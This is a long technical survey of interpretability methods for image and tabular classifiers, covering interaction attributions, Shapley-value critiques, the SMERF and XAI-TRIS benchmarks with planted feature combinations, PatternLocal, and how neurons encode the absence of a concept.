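Janizek and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Integrated Hessians on a network that computes XOR. Integrated Gradients gives identical attributions at (0,0) and (1,1), while Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1,1). For the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which gives XOR on binary inputs, the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is ¼. At (1,1), Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are therefore −½ each, and the main effects are ½ each. The total is correctly 0, but the separate terms show that the negative interaction cancels two positive main effects.

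Networks built from ReLUs are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus, without retraining the network. A parameter β sets how closely the curve follows the ReLU. At an input of 0, the ReLU gives 0 and SoftPlus with β = 10 gives about 0.07. The explanation therefore describes a slightly different network, although Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the outputs and ordinary attributions change very little.

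Shapley interaction indices need no derivatives. The original Shapley Interaction Index averages the pairwise interaction over all the ways of switching the other features on or off, with weights like those in the Shapley value. With only two features, the index equals the last column of the table. However, the index lacks completeness. For AND at (1,1), the two single features get ½ each and the pair gets 1, which adds up to 2 although the score rose by only 1. Later variants, such as the Shapley–Taylor index and k-SII, restore completeness by changing how much credit single features and pairs receive.

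These methods disagree when more than two features interact. Suppose a classifier requires three marks at once, with the score x₁x₂x₃, and all three are present. If the explanation may include only single marks and pairs, it has to spread the three-way effect over them:

| Method | Each single mark | Each pair | Total over three marks and three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
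| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every row is complete, but a reader could draw different conclusions from each. The negative value from k-SII seems to show that each mark counts against the class, but in this model a mark on its own has no effect.

Tsang and colleagues object to using the interaction as an attribution. Suppose a model of film reviews scores "bad" at −1, "awful" at −1, the two together at −1.2 and neither at 0. The pairwise interaction is −1.2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0.8, which is positive because the second word adds little to the first. A display that colours positive numbers as praise would show "bad" and "awful" as a favourable pair. The 0.8 correctly measures how far the joint score departs from the sum of the separate scores, but a reader who wants to know what the pair contributed needs the joint score of −1.2.

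### Giving joint credit to a group

Archipelago, a system by Tsang and colleagues, separates finding interactions from scoring them. It computes the interaction between every pair of features twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It averages the squares of the two results, then merges the strongest pairs into groups where they share a feature. A group's score is the model's output with only that group's features at their actual values, minus the output with all features at the baseline.

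Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago's detection step on artificial functions of 40 features. On a function built from products, it found the interacting pairs perfectly, and the other methods also did well. On three functions built from AND conditions on up to 20 features, its AUC was 1.0, while the other applicable methods scored between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Two features in a 20-feature condition interact only if the other 18 all have the required values. A method that sets those 18 by coin toss gets them all right once in 262,144 trials on average, whereas Archipelago checks the actual input directly. The researchers chose the functions to suit the settings that Archipelago examines, so the gap may be smaller on other models.

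Their test on photographs is weaker evidence, because a method scores well on it by highlighting the object a person would name. Their group scores distinguished segments of the predicted class from other segments with an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.786 for Integrated Gradients.

Shapley Sets also gives joint credit. In an example from Sivill and Flach, the model is f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is all zeros. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1, yet setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃. To find the groups, it checks whether a feature interacts with the set of all the others and, if so, repeatedly halves that set to find the feature's partners. The number of steps grows roughly as n log n for n features.

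Sivill and Flach report zero error for their method on three artificial functions and errors of 0.34 to 1.14 for Shapley values. But they define the correct answer as the joint value of each group, so any method that divides that value among the group's members must do worse. A more useful result is that grouping prevents a reader from treating x₂ and x₃ as inputs that can each change the output on their own.

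Joint credit also discards information about how features interact. In the example with two marks, Archipelago and Shapley Sets both put the timestamp and the logo into one group with a score of 1, under OR as well as AND. Under the average, they keep the marks separate and give each ½. The methods therefore show that the marks interact, but not whether the classifier needs both or either. Archipelago's squared interaction doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the interaction is 1 under AND and −1 under OR, and both have the same square.

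### Why images need grouping first

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, which form about 1.26 billion pairs and 21 trillion groups of three. Computing the interaction between two pixels requires at least one run of the network with both removed. At 1,000 runs per second, computing all the pairwise interactions for a single image would take about 15 days.

Integrated Hessians computes many second derivatives in parallel, which helps with larger inputs. Janizek and colleagues timed it on 1,000 samples against an approximation of the Shapley Interaction Index. They estimated that the approximation would need 1,000 hours with 500 features. Even with the faster method, the output can contain over a billion numbers, too many for a person to read.

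Tsang and colleagues therefore divide photographs into patches called superpixels before looking for interactions. With 50 patches there are 1,225 pairs, and Archipelago's two settings take 2,552 runs. However, the explanation omits interactions inside a patch, including the comparisons between neighbouring pixels that reveal blur and texture. Patch boundaries can also make the explanation misleading. If a boundary cuts through a logo and the classifier needs the whole logo, the explanation shows an interaction between two patches, although a person sees one object.

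Shapley Sets can handle more features, but it works best when the model splits into separate parts. For f = x₁x₂x₃, it returns one number for the entire input, which Sivill and Flach acknowledge is not useful as an explanation. An image network mixes pixels over many layers, so a strict test for interaction would probably put most pixels in one group. A looser threshold would give smaller groups, but their makeup would depend on the threshold chosen.

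### Labels for how a feature acts

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) presents a taxonomy intended to describe the relation between features in words. It compares the effect of adding a feature to a background example (the standalone effect) with the effect of removing it from the actual input (the in-context effect). The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. The method also measures how far the remaining features move the output without that feature.

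At (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), the timestamp gets a different label under each rule:

| Rule | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Effect of the logo alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | Amplified |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | Redundant |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | Standalone |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 1 | Reversed |

The taxonomy also labels features as inactive or gated. A feature is inactive if it has no relevant effect alone or in context, and gated if an unmet condition on another feature switches its effect off. For example, if the model computes AND and only the timestamp is present, the missing logo gates the timestamp. Detecting this requires background examples that sometimes include the logo, because with a baseline of (0,0) the logo is absent from every comparison and the timestamp never has an effect.

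Oh uses averages over background data, but even the pairwise interaction calculated from these averages can leave the rule ambiguous. Suppose all four combinations of marks are equally likely. For OR at (1,1), the average score is ¾ if neither mark is known and 1 if either or both are known, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. For AND at (1,0), the average is ¼ if neither mark is known, ½ if only the timestamp is known, and 0 if the logo's absence is known, so the interaction is 0 − ½ − 0 + ¼ = −¼. The logo's individual effect distinguishes the two cases, because knowing only whether the logo is present raises the average by ¼ for OR and lowers it by ¼ for AND.

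Oh first tested whether the method finds interacting pairs, using eight synthetic scenarios with eight features each: an additive function, one interacting pair, a suppressor, two pairs, XOR, a three-way product, an interaction that occurs only under a condition, and a pair with correlated inputs. When the model was the true function, an average of 99.8% of the top-ranked pairs were correct, and the method found no false interactions in the additive function. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy samples, the average was 86% to 91%, compared with 94% to 95% for k-SII.

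A second set of eight scenarios (additive, pair, AND, OR, maximum, gate, reversal and XOR) tested the labels. The labels for trained models matched those for the true functions in 95% of cases when the threshold for a relevant effect was 10% of the output's standard deviation. Lowering the threshold to 1% reduced the agreement to between 60% and 70%.

Another test checked the labels against what the generating function implied. The table gives the share of correct labels:

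| Information used | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's own effects | 98% | 76% | 74% | 100% | 97% |
| k-SII values of the feature and pair | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| k-SII values, with the sign of the remaining features' attribution | 98% | 73% | 89% | 100% | 95% |

The zeros follow from the design, because those two numbers alone cannot distinguish gated features from redundant ones. When the attribution of the remaining features is also included, k-SII does about as well as Oh's method. Oh therefore presents the labels, rather than more accurate interaction detection, as the contribution.

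The labels also add information to ordinary attributions on real data. In four tabular datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. In a model of insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged about +$7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and −$8,800 for smokers below that. A single attribution for smoking cannot show how much of it depends on body-mass index.

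None of these tests used images, and Oh did not test whether the labels help people. With 50 patches and 100 background images, the method would need about 15,000 runs per photograph. It would also have to paste patches from one photograph into another, which creates images unlike the training data. For classification, Oh explains probabilities while Tsang and colleagues explain class scores, so the two methods can disagree about whether the same features interact.

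### Credit for features that change nothing

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can mislead people even when they are calculated exactly. Their later paper with Olivier Létoffé, *The Explanation Game* (2025), gives a small example from a family of models with two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the model's output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −2 when x₂ = 0 and 2 when x₂ = 1.

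The input is (1,1), and unknown features take each value half the time. The average output is ½ if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 1½ if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1½) = 0, and that of x₂ is ½(1½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. x₂ gets all the credit, although x₁ = 1 guarantees this prediction whatever the value of x₂.

The 2023 paper defines relevance through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the paper's main example, a classifier with four binary features outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. At (0,0,0,0) it outputs 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ is both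 necessary and enough to guarantee this output, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every non-constant Boolean function of four variables, 65,534 in all, at each of its 16 inputs:

| Problem | Functions with the problem at any input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a value other than 0 | 99.67% | 75% |
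| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets 0 | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages for functions are high partly because a function is counted if just one of its 16 inputs is bad. The count also gives every function equal weight, including irregular ones that a trained classifier may rarely resemble. Still, it shows that the problem can occur without specially constructed functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with the most serious problem exist for any number of variables from four up, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the argument to non-Boolean classifiers.

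One defense of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. In the four-feature example, the classifier can output 1 only when x₁ = 0, so learning that x₁ = 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. A positive value for x₁ correctly reflects this increase. Shapley's axioms guarantee a value of 0 for a feature that the model ignores everywhere, but not for one that makes no difference at a particular input. This defense justifies the calculation, but it doesn't justify the common interpretation that changing a feature with a high value would change the prediction.

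Using a fixed baseline instead of averaging does not fix the four-feature example. With a baseline of (1,1,1,1), the irrelevant feature x₁ still gets the largest value, ¼, while the others get −1/12 each.

Marques-Silva and colleagues now blame the payoff that the Shapley formula divides, not the formula itself. They propose new scores that connect Shapley values to sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee the prediction. A simple payoff of this kind is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 for any other set. In the four-feature example, x₁ then gets 0 and the others get ⅓ each. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still calls the usual Shapley scores a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. Checking sufficiency takes a lot of computation, however, because the guarantee has to hold for every value of the remaining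 features.

A payoff based on sufficiency also does not show how features interact. For the timestamp and the logo at (1,1), either mark alone guarantees the score under OR, while AND, the average and XOR require both. Yet dividing the payoff gives (½, ½) under all four rules. Ordinary Shapley values at least separate XOR from the other three.

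## Tests with planted combinations of features

For the timestamp and the logo, the rule was a formula, so we could calculate what a correct explanation would contain. Trained networks don't come with such a formula, so to test attribution methods on networks that combine features, researchers plant a combination in the training images and check that the network has learned it.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* tests saliency methods on planted combinations of features, using a benchmark called SMERF. Its motivating example is a classifier that recognises baseball bats. The classifier may have learned that a hitter and a glove usually mean there is a bat, in which case a correct saliency map would highlight the hitter and the glove. Many evaluations instead reward a map for highlighting the bat, because people expect the classifier to use it.

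### Seven rules for a letter and two boxes

SMERF's images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. An image can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels or none, and a small box of 4 by 4 pixels or none. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images. One of seven rules sets the labels:

| Rule | The label is 1 if |
|---|---|
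| Large box | The large box is present |
| Letter | The letter is B |
| Both boxes | The large and the small box are both present |
| Conditional 1 | With the small box: the large box is present. Without it: the letter is B |
| Conditional 2 | With the large box: the small box is present. Without it: the letter is B |
| Conditional 3 | With the small box: the letter is B. Without it: the large box is present |
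| Conditional 4 | With the large box: the letter is B. Without it: the small box is present |

The paper calls the "large box" and "letter" rules simple, because a single object decides the label, and calls the other five complex. The training data for each rule excludes images that the rule doesn't label, such as images without a letter under the "letter" rule.

The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each rule and measured its accuracy on new images from every group. Because they generate the images, they can also make images that differ in only one object. Under the rule "both boxes", erasing the small box from an image with both boxes should switch the prediction from 1 to 0, and replacing an A with a B should change nothing. Repeating this for all subsets of objects checks whether the network follows the whole rule.

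Accuracy was 100% in every group for the simple rules and at least 96.8% for "both boxes". For the conditional rules, it fell to 90% in the worst group. Some of those networks therefore fail to follow the rule they were trained on for a noticeable share of images, and a correct map of such an image could still lose points.

For each group, the ground truth lists the objects that a map should highlight and those it should avoid. If an image contains a letter and both boxes, and the rule is "both boxes", a map should highlight the boxes and avoid the letter.

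### Scoring the maps

The researchers score the maps in two ways. One is intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap. If the relevant objects cover K pixels, the researchers blur the map slightly and keep its K strongest pixels. They then divide the number of pixels that lie in both sets by the number that lie in at least one. If m of the map's K pixels fall on the relevant objects, the score is

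m ÷ (2K − m)

The researchers count a score above 0.5 as correct and describe this threshold as lenient. Under the formula, a score exceeds 0.5 only if more than two thirds of the strongest pixels fall on the relevant objects.

Overlap counts only the K strongest pixels. In one of the paper's examples, a map gives every pixel of a relevant object the value 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object the value 0.8. The irrelevant object receives 24% of the total attribution, but its overlap is 0 because none of its pixels are among the K strongest. The paper's main score is therefore the share of attribution on the relevant objects (Attr% with those objects as the region). A method succeeds on a group of images if this share exceeds 50%.

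The tests cover ten leading methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP. Some have several variants.

### Average and worst-case results

The paper plots the scores in charts and interprets them mainly by whether they pass the threshold:

| Measure | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | Above 0.5 for most methods | Below 0.5 for every method |
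| Overlap in a method's worst group | Failures for every method | Lower than for simple rules, for every method |
| Average Attr% | Above 50% for most methods | Mostly below 50% |

The gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation had a low Attr% even for simple rules. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did well on simple rules and barely reached 50% on average for complex ones. However, Attr% varied widely between groups. One variant of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed in every group for both simple rules. For complex rules, one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation was the only method to succeed in every group, and it did so only for the "both boxes" rule.

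Adding irrelevant objects made the maps worse even when the rule stayed simple. Under the rule "large box", every method gave the large box a smaller share of attribution when a letter was also present. Averaged over all groups, the share on relevant objects fell steadily as the number of objects rose, and the share on irrelevant ones grew.

This looks like a clear error in the method, since the letter does not affect the label. However, the researchers checked the predicted class, and a letter might shift the class score slightly without changing the class. A map that reflects this shift could correctly assign the letter some attribution, but it's hard to see how such a small effect could justify most of the map's attribution.

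Attr% also depends on object size. The small box has 16 pixels and the large box has 100, so a map that gives every white pixel the same value puts 86% of its attribution on the large box. To account for size, the researchers compared the average value per pixel. For the rule "large box", the relevant object had the higher average in every group. For some groups under complex rules, the irrelevant objects had much higher averages than the relevant ones, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

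### Other networks and backgrounds

The small network used for the simple rules could not learn the complex ones well enough, so the researchers used a larger network for those. The maps for complex rules might therefore have been worse because of the network rather than the rules. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with AlexNet and VGG16, two well-known image networks, and again found lower average and worst-case scores for complex rules.

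The tests also included networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. Earlier work had suggested that gradient maps of such networks are better at ignoring irrelevant objects. The gradient and SmoothGrad improved on simple rules, but the scores of all methods still dropped sharply on complex ones.

Other versions of the images had random coloured pixels or photographs of baseball stadiums in place of the black background. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* reports that scores dropped more with the stadiums than with the random pixels. In each method's worst group, Attr% was far below 50% even for simple rules. The gap between simple and complex rules was smaller than on black backgrounds, perhaps because the scores for simple rules were already low.

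The stadium networks classified 93% to 99% of test images correctly, depending on the rule, so they didn't follow the rules perfectly. Even so, the results suggest that tests on a black background overestimate how well the methods work on real images.

### Telling four models apart

An engineer usually doesn't know the rule a model follows and wants to learn it from the map. The conference slides for *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* put the viewer in this position. The viewer sees maps of the same image for four models and has to decide whether any of them relies only on the letter. Two do, one uses the large box, and one uses both boxes. But all the maps highlight every object to some extent, so it's hard to tell which two models rely only on the letter.

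The puzzle is an illustration, and the paper reports no experiment in which people tried to solve it. But in one of the example maps, Integrated Gradients made the large box look like the most important object, even though the model used only the letter.

### When the correct mask depends on how the rule is written

For the conditional rules, some low scores may come from the ground truth. Take Conditional 2 and write b = 1 if the large box is present, s = 1 if the small box is present and l = 1 if the letter is B, with 0 otherwise. The label is then

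bs + (1 − b)l = l + bs − bl

With the letter A and no boxes as the baseline, the label starts at 0. Shapley values divide each product equally between its features, so for images with the letter B they are:

| Boxes in the image | SMERF's ground truth | Large box | Small box | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small box | Letter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large box | Large box | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0 | ½ | ½ |

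When the large box is present, exact Shapley values assign half of their absolute attribution to the letter, which is irrelevant according to the ground truth. Even exact values would therefore miss the threshold, which requires more than 50% on the relevant objects.

The published results follow a similar pattern. Under Conditional 2, most methods succeeded in a group with only the small box, and all failed in groups with only the large box or with both boxes. Thirteen of 15 methods and variants had their lowest Attr% on images with the large box and the letter B. The match is only suggestive, because most of these methods don't compute Shapley values and several use a black baseline. Many also gave the letter more attribution than the box, whereas exact Shapley values give them equal amounts.

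We can also write Conditional 2 in a different order. If the letter is B, the label is 0 when the large box appears without the small one and 1 otherwise. If the letter is not B, the label is 1 only when both boxes are present. This version gives every training image the same label as the original, but it suggests a different ground truth for an image with the letter B and both boxes, because the letter and the small box guarantee a label of 1 whether or not the large box is present.

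Experiments that add or remove objects confirm the rule's outputs, but they can't show which version of the rule a network follows, because the versions make the same predictions. They therefore don't establish a unique set of relevant objects. This problem doesn't arise for the rules "large box", "letter" and "both boxes", where the irrelevant objects never change the label. These three rules provide the clearest evidence in SMERF of errors by saliency methods.

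### Two shapes that are always present

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) plant a combination of two shapes that both appear in every image. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the shapes are tetrominoes, which are made of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. A T-shaped one sits near the top left corner and an L-shaped one near the bottom right. In the XOR task, each shape either brightens or darkens the background. The class is 0 if both shapes have the same effect and 1 if they have opposite effects.

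The variable t is 1 if the T brightens the background and −1 if it darkens it, and u is defined the same way for the L. The class depends only on the product t × u. All four combinations are equally common, so a network must use both shapes to classify images with better than 50% accuracy.

This makes it hard to define which pixels are important. Clark and colleagues require an important feature to be associated with the class either statistically or by construction. In the XOR task, no single pixel of either shape is statistically associated with the class. The same is true of suppressors, which only help a network use other features. The shapes in the XOR task count as important only because the researchers built the classes from them.

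The benchmark also has a linear task, where each class has its own shape in a fixed place, and two other non-linear tasks. In one, the shape changes the strength of the background instead of being added to it. In the other, which Clark and colleagues call RIGID, the shape appears at a random position and angle. Each task has three versions of the background:

- White noise, where every pixel varies independently.
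- Smoothed noise, where nearby pixels have similar values. A network can use pixels beside a shape to estimate the background behind it and subtract it, which makes those pixels suppressors.
- Grey photographs from ImageNet.

On the XOR task, a convolutional network and a fully connected network (in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer) both averaged at least 99.9% accuracy on all three backgrounds. A linear model could do no better than chance.

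### Where edge detectors did as well

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. One of their scores, importance mass accuracy, is the same as Attr%. The two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before smoothing, so a map that spreads importance evenly across the image scores about 12.5%, or slightly more after smoothing widens the shapes.

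Another score uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the map as a pile of earth and the correct mask as the places where the earth belongs. The distance is the average number of pixels the earth has to travel, and the score is 1 minus this distance divided by the greatest distance between two pixels, about 89. Such scores are useful for comparing methods, but they can be high even when a map is inaccurate. If all the earth has to travel 10 pixels, which is more than the width of a block, the score is still 0.89.

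On the XOR task with smoothed noise, and on RIGID, a simple edge detector called a Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods. The filter responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Smoothing removes these from the background but leaves the outlines of the shapes fairly sharp, so the filter finds the shapes easily.

Most attribution methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the suppressors, which they count as false positives. However, as with the watermark on the cat and dog pictures, a map that highlights a suppressor can correctly show what the network relies on and still mislead people about which features are related to the class. The benchmark tests only whether a map shows class-related features.

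The edge detector's result shows a weakness in the score as well as in the methods. The detector would produce the same map for a network with random weights, so a method can get a high score without using any information about the network.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal that each neuron responds to, did best on the XOR task with the fully connected network. Clark and colleagues expected this, because the methods learn the complete pattern for both classes and the two shapes are always in the same place. But the fixed positions also make the correct mask the same for every image. A fixed drawing of a T and an L would therefore get a perfect score without using the network or the image, even though it could not show why one image belongs to class 0 and another to class 1.

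### A method for removing false positives

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method that aims to remove suppressors from the map. For example, if x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance, a linear model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Its weights, 1 and −1, make the two inputs look equally important, although x₂ contains no signal.

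PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation of the network near the image, such as the one LIME produces. It applies the approximation's weights w to training images in the same neighbourhood, which gives each image a response y = w·x. It then measures how strongly each feature varies with the response:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y) ÷ (Var(y) + λ)

Here λ is a small number that keeps the estimate stable. In the linear example, the response is y = s. The disturbance d is independent of s, so x₂ gets zero attribution and x₁ gets all of it.

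The paper also works through an XOR-like example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The score (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so it separates the classes perfectly. At s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 0, the score's gradient is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor x₃ the same importance as x₁. PatternLocal's values are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0, which gives x₃ no importance.

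The proof that x₃ gets exactly 0 assumes that the neighbourhood has the same covariances as the whole dataset, which holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a variance of 1 and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio becomes 7 : 11 : 2. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the ratio approaches the gradient's 1 : 2 : 1. A wide neighbourhood removes suppressors better, but its linear approximation may describe the network less accurately near the image being explained.

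Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS against LIME, Integrated Gradients, four other attribution methods and two edge detectors. They plot the XOR scores against the strength of the shapes. With the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly did best on both the earth mover's distance and the share of attribution outside the shapes. In another XOR test, on 8 by 8 images, they gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable, while the other methods' scores got worse.

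The test suited PatternLocal in two ways. The method works best when the training images are aligned, and in the XOR task the shapes never move. The researchers also tuned its settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, to minimise the distance from the correct masks on validation images. They did the same for every method with adjustable settings, but the gradient and the edge detectors had none. This tuning requires correct masks, which an engineer who does not know what a network relies on would not have.

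On brain scans with planted lesions, the results depended on whether the researchers scored the whole map or only its highest values. Over the whole map, PatternLocal put 3.1% of its attribution on the lesions and Integrated Gradients put 10.6%. When the researchers kept only values above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance, but Integrated Gradients still put a larger share on the lesions, averaging 46% against 17%. These shares varied widely between images. The task does not test combinations of separate features, but it shows that PatternLocal's advantage on XOR may not carry over to other images.

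### What a perfect score leaves out

SMERF and XAI-TRIS represent a combination of features by a union mask, which contains the pixels of all the features. A map can therefore score well without showing that there is a combination. For example, under SMERF's "both boxes" rule, a map that puts all its attribution on the large box has an Attr% of 100%, although the network cannot follow the rule without the small box.

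The overlap score has the same problem. The two boxes cover 116 pixels. If the map's 116 strongest pixels are the 100 in the large box and 16 in the background, the score is 100 ÷ (232 − 100) = 0.76, well above the threshold.

Clark and colleagues deliberately penalise a map only lightly for leaving out pixels, because a network may use only part of a shape. That is reasonable within one shape, but a network cannot solve the XOR task with only the T. A map that highlights only the T still gets a perfect importance mass accuracy. A better score would measure each shape separately and report the lower result. The earth mover's distance does penalise a map of only the T, because half of the attribution belongs on the other shape, at the other end of the image.

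A map that highlights both boxes and nothing else gets a perfect score on this stricter test whether the network needs both boxes or either one alone, because the union mask for an image with both is the same in each case. Shapley values give each box ½ under AND and under OR, as they did for the timestamp and the logo. An engineer therefore can't tell from the map whether erasing one box would change the prediction.

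If the rule is "both boxes" and a map highlights an irrelevant letter, that is a method error, because a map can leave the letter dark. A map's failure to distinguish AND from OR on this image is a format limit if the map must divide credit in this way. SMERF's low scores are evidence of method errors, but they don't measure the format limit, because even a map with no errors wouldn't show which rule the model uses.

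SMERF's existing images could be used to test for the rule. An evaluator could show someone an explanation of an image with both boxes and ask what the network would predict if the small box were removed. The correct answer is 0 under AND and 1 under OR, and the evaluator can confirm it by running the network on the edited image.

Reporting the interaction between the boxes would provide the missing information, since its sign differs between AND and OR. Expanding Conditional 2 as l + bs − bl also makes it readable. The letter B adds 1, the two boxes together add 1, and the large box cancels the letter's contribution. All these terms can be calculated with only eight runs of the network, because the letter is either A or B and each of the two boxes is either present or absent, but someone has to identify the objects first.

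None of the attribution methods tested on SMERF or XAI-TRIS reports interactions between features, so these results do not show how well interaction methods would do. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* checks whether an explanation recovers a planted rule in images, while Oh's tests of AND and OR use only numerical features.

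## Absence as a reason for a prediction

Under SMERF's "both boxes" rule, an image with only the large box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. Adding the small box would change the label to 1, but the image has no small-box pixels for a saliency map to highlight.

A model relies on the absence of a feature from an image if adding the feature, with everything else held fixed, would change the model's output. This is the ordinary definition of reliance, applied to an image without the feature. For example, a network that uses a timestamp to recognise "cancer" in X-rays may also rely on the timestamp's absence when it classifies an X-ray without one.

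Adding an object to a photograph covers whatever was behind it, so nobody can add one and hold everything else fixed. If someone pastes a cat over a dog's face, the "dog" score may fall because the cat is evidence against "dog" or because the face is hidden.

### Four cases

The simplest case is a mark missing from a fixed place, such as a timestamp that the cancer centre always prints in the top-left corner. Zhou and colleagues describe a dataset in which positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network can predict "negative" because the top edge has no watermark, and a map that highlights that edge is then correct. Their test therefore counts attribution anywhere in the joint effective region.

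If the centre prints the timestamp at a random position, an image without one is missing it from every possible position. The network can detect a timestamp from one position, but it must check every position to rule one out.

Black pixels have the value 0, but they can also be a feature that is present, such as a black ball. To test whether a network relies on a corner being black or only on the timestamp being missing, an engineer can paint the corner grey. This changes the score if the network relies on the black corner, but should not change it if the network relies only on the missing timestamp, because a grey corner has no timestamp either.

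Finally, a network may predict "no cancer" as a default answer, because it has found nothing in favour of "cancer". This differs from active suppression, where the timestamp lowers the "no cancer" score. Let x be 1 if the timestamp is present and 0 otherwise, and compare two networks:

| Network | "No cancer" score | "Cancer" score | Clean X-ray (x = 0) | Marked X-ray (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
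| Default answer | 1 | 2x | 1 against 0 | 1 against 2 |
| Active suppression | 1 − 2x | 0 | 1 against 0 | −1 against 0 |

Both networks predict "no cancer" for the X-ray without a timestamp and "cancer" for the one with it. Their probabilities also agree, because softmax, the usual formula for turning class scores into probabilities, uses only the differences between scores. Each network gives "no cancer" a probability of 73% without the timestamp and 27% with it, so an engineer who sees only the probabilities can't tell the networks apart.

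In the default network, the "no cancer" score is always 1, so its saliency map is blank for every baseline, even though the prediction depends on the timestamp. An engineer can avoid this by computing the map for the difference between the two scores, which is 1 − 2x in both networks.

### How a neuron encodes an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define encoded absence for any neuron or output of a network. A neuron z encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers its activation:

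z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0)

Here C is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and x is the rest of the image. A concept is a family of input patterns, such as pictures of dog snouts, that have the same effect on the neuron. The definition applies to one image context at a time, so a neuron may encode an absence in some images but not others. In the table above, the "no cancer" score encodes the absence of the timestamp under active suppression but not under the default answer.

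To show that networks can encode absences, Hesse and colleagues construct a neuron that is active when a concept is missing. It combines a source of positive activation with a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept.

For example, let a be 1 if the network detects the features of an Irish setter, and let b be 1 if it detects the snout of a similar breed, such as a Sussex spaniel. Otherwise, each is 0. A neuron with only the negative weight computes ReLU(−b), which is 0 whether or not the spaniel's snout is there. Adding a as the positive source gives ReLU(a − b), which is 1 if the network detects the setter's features but not the spaniel's snout, and 0 otherwise.

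The positive activation can also come from an average over the previous layer or from the neuron's bias, which is a constant. With a bias of 1, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − b) and is active for every image without the snout, even an empty one. A bias is therefore a more stable source than an average when an image contains very little.

The source of a neuron's activation affects what a saliency map can show. With ReLU(a − b), a map can highlight the setter's features, which makes the neuron look like an ordinary setter detector. With ReLU(1 − b), the bias activates the neuron and nothing in the image does. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients would attribute the activation to the bias, but they wouldn't show which concept would have cancelled it.

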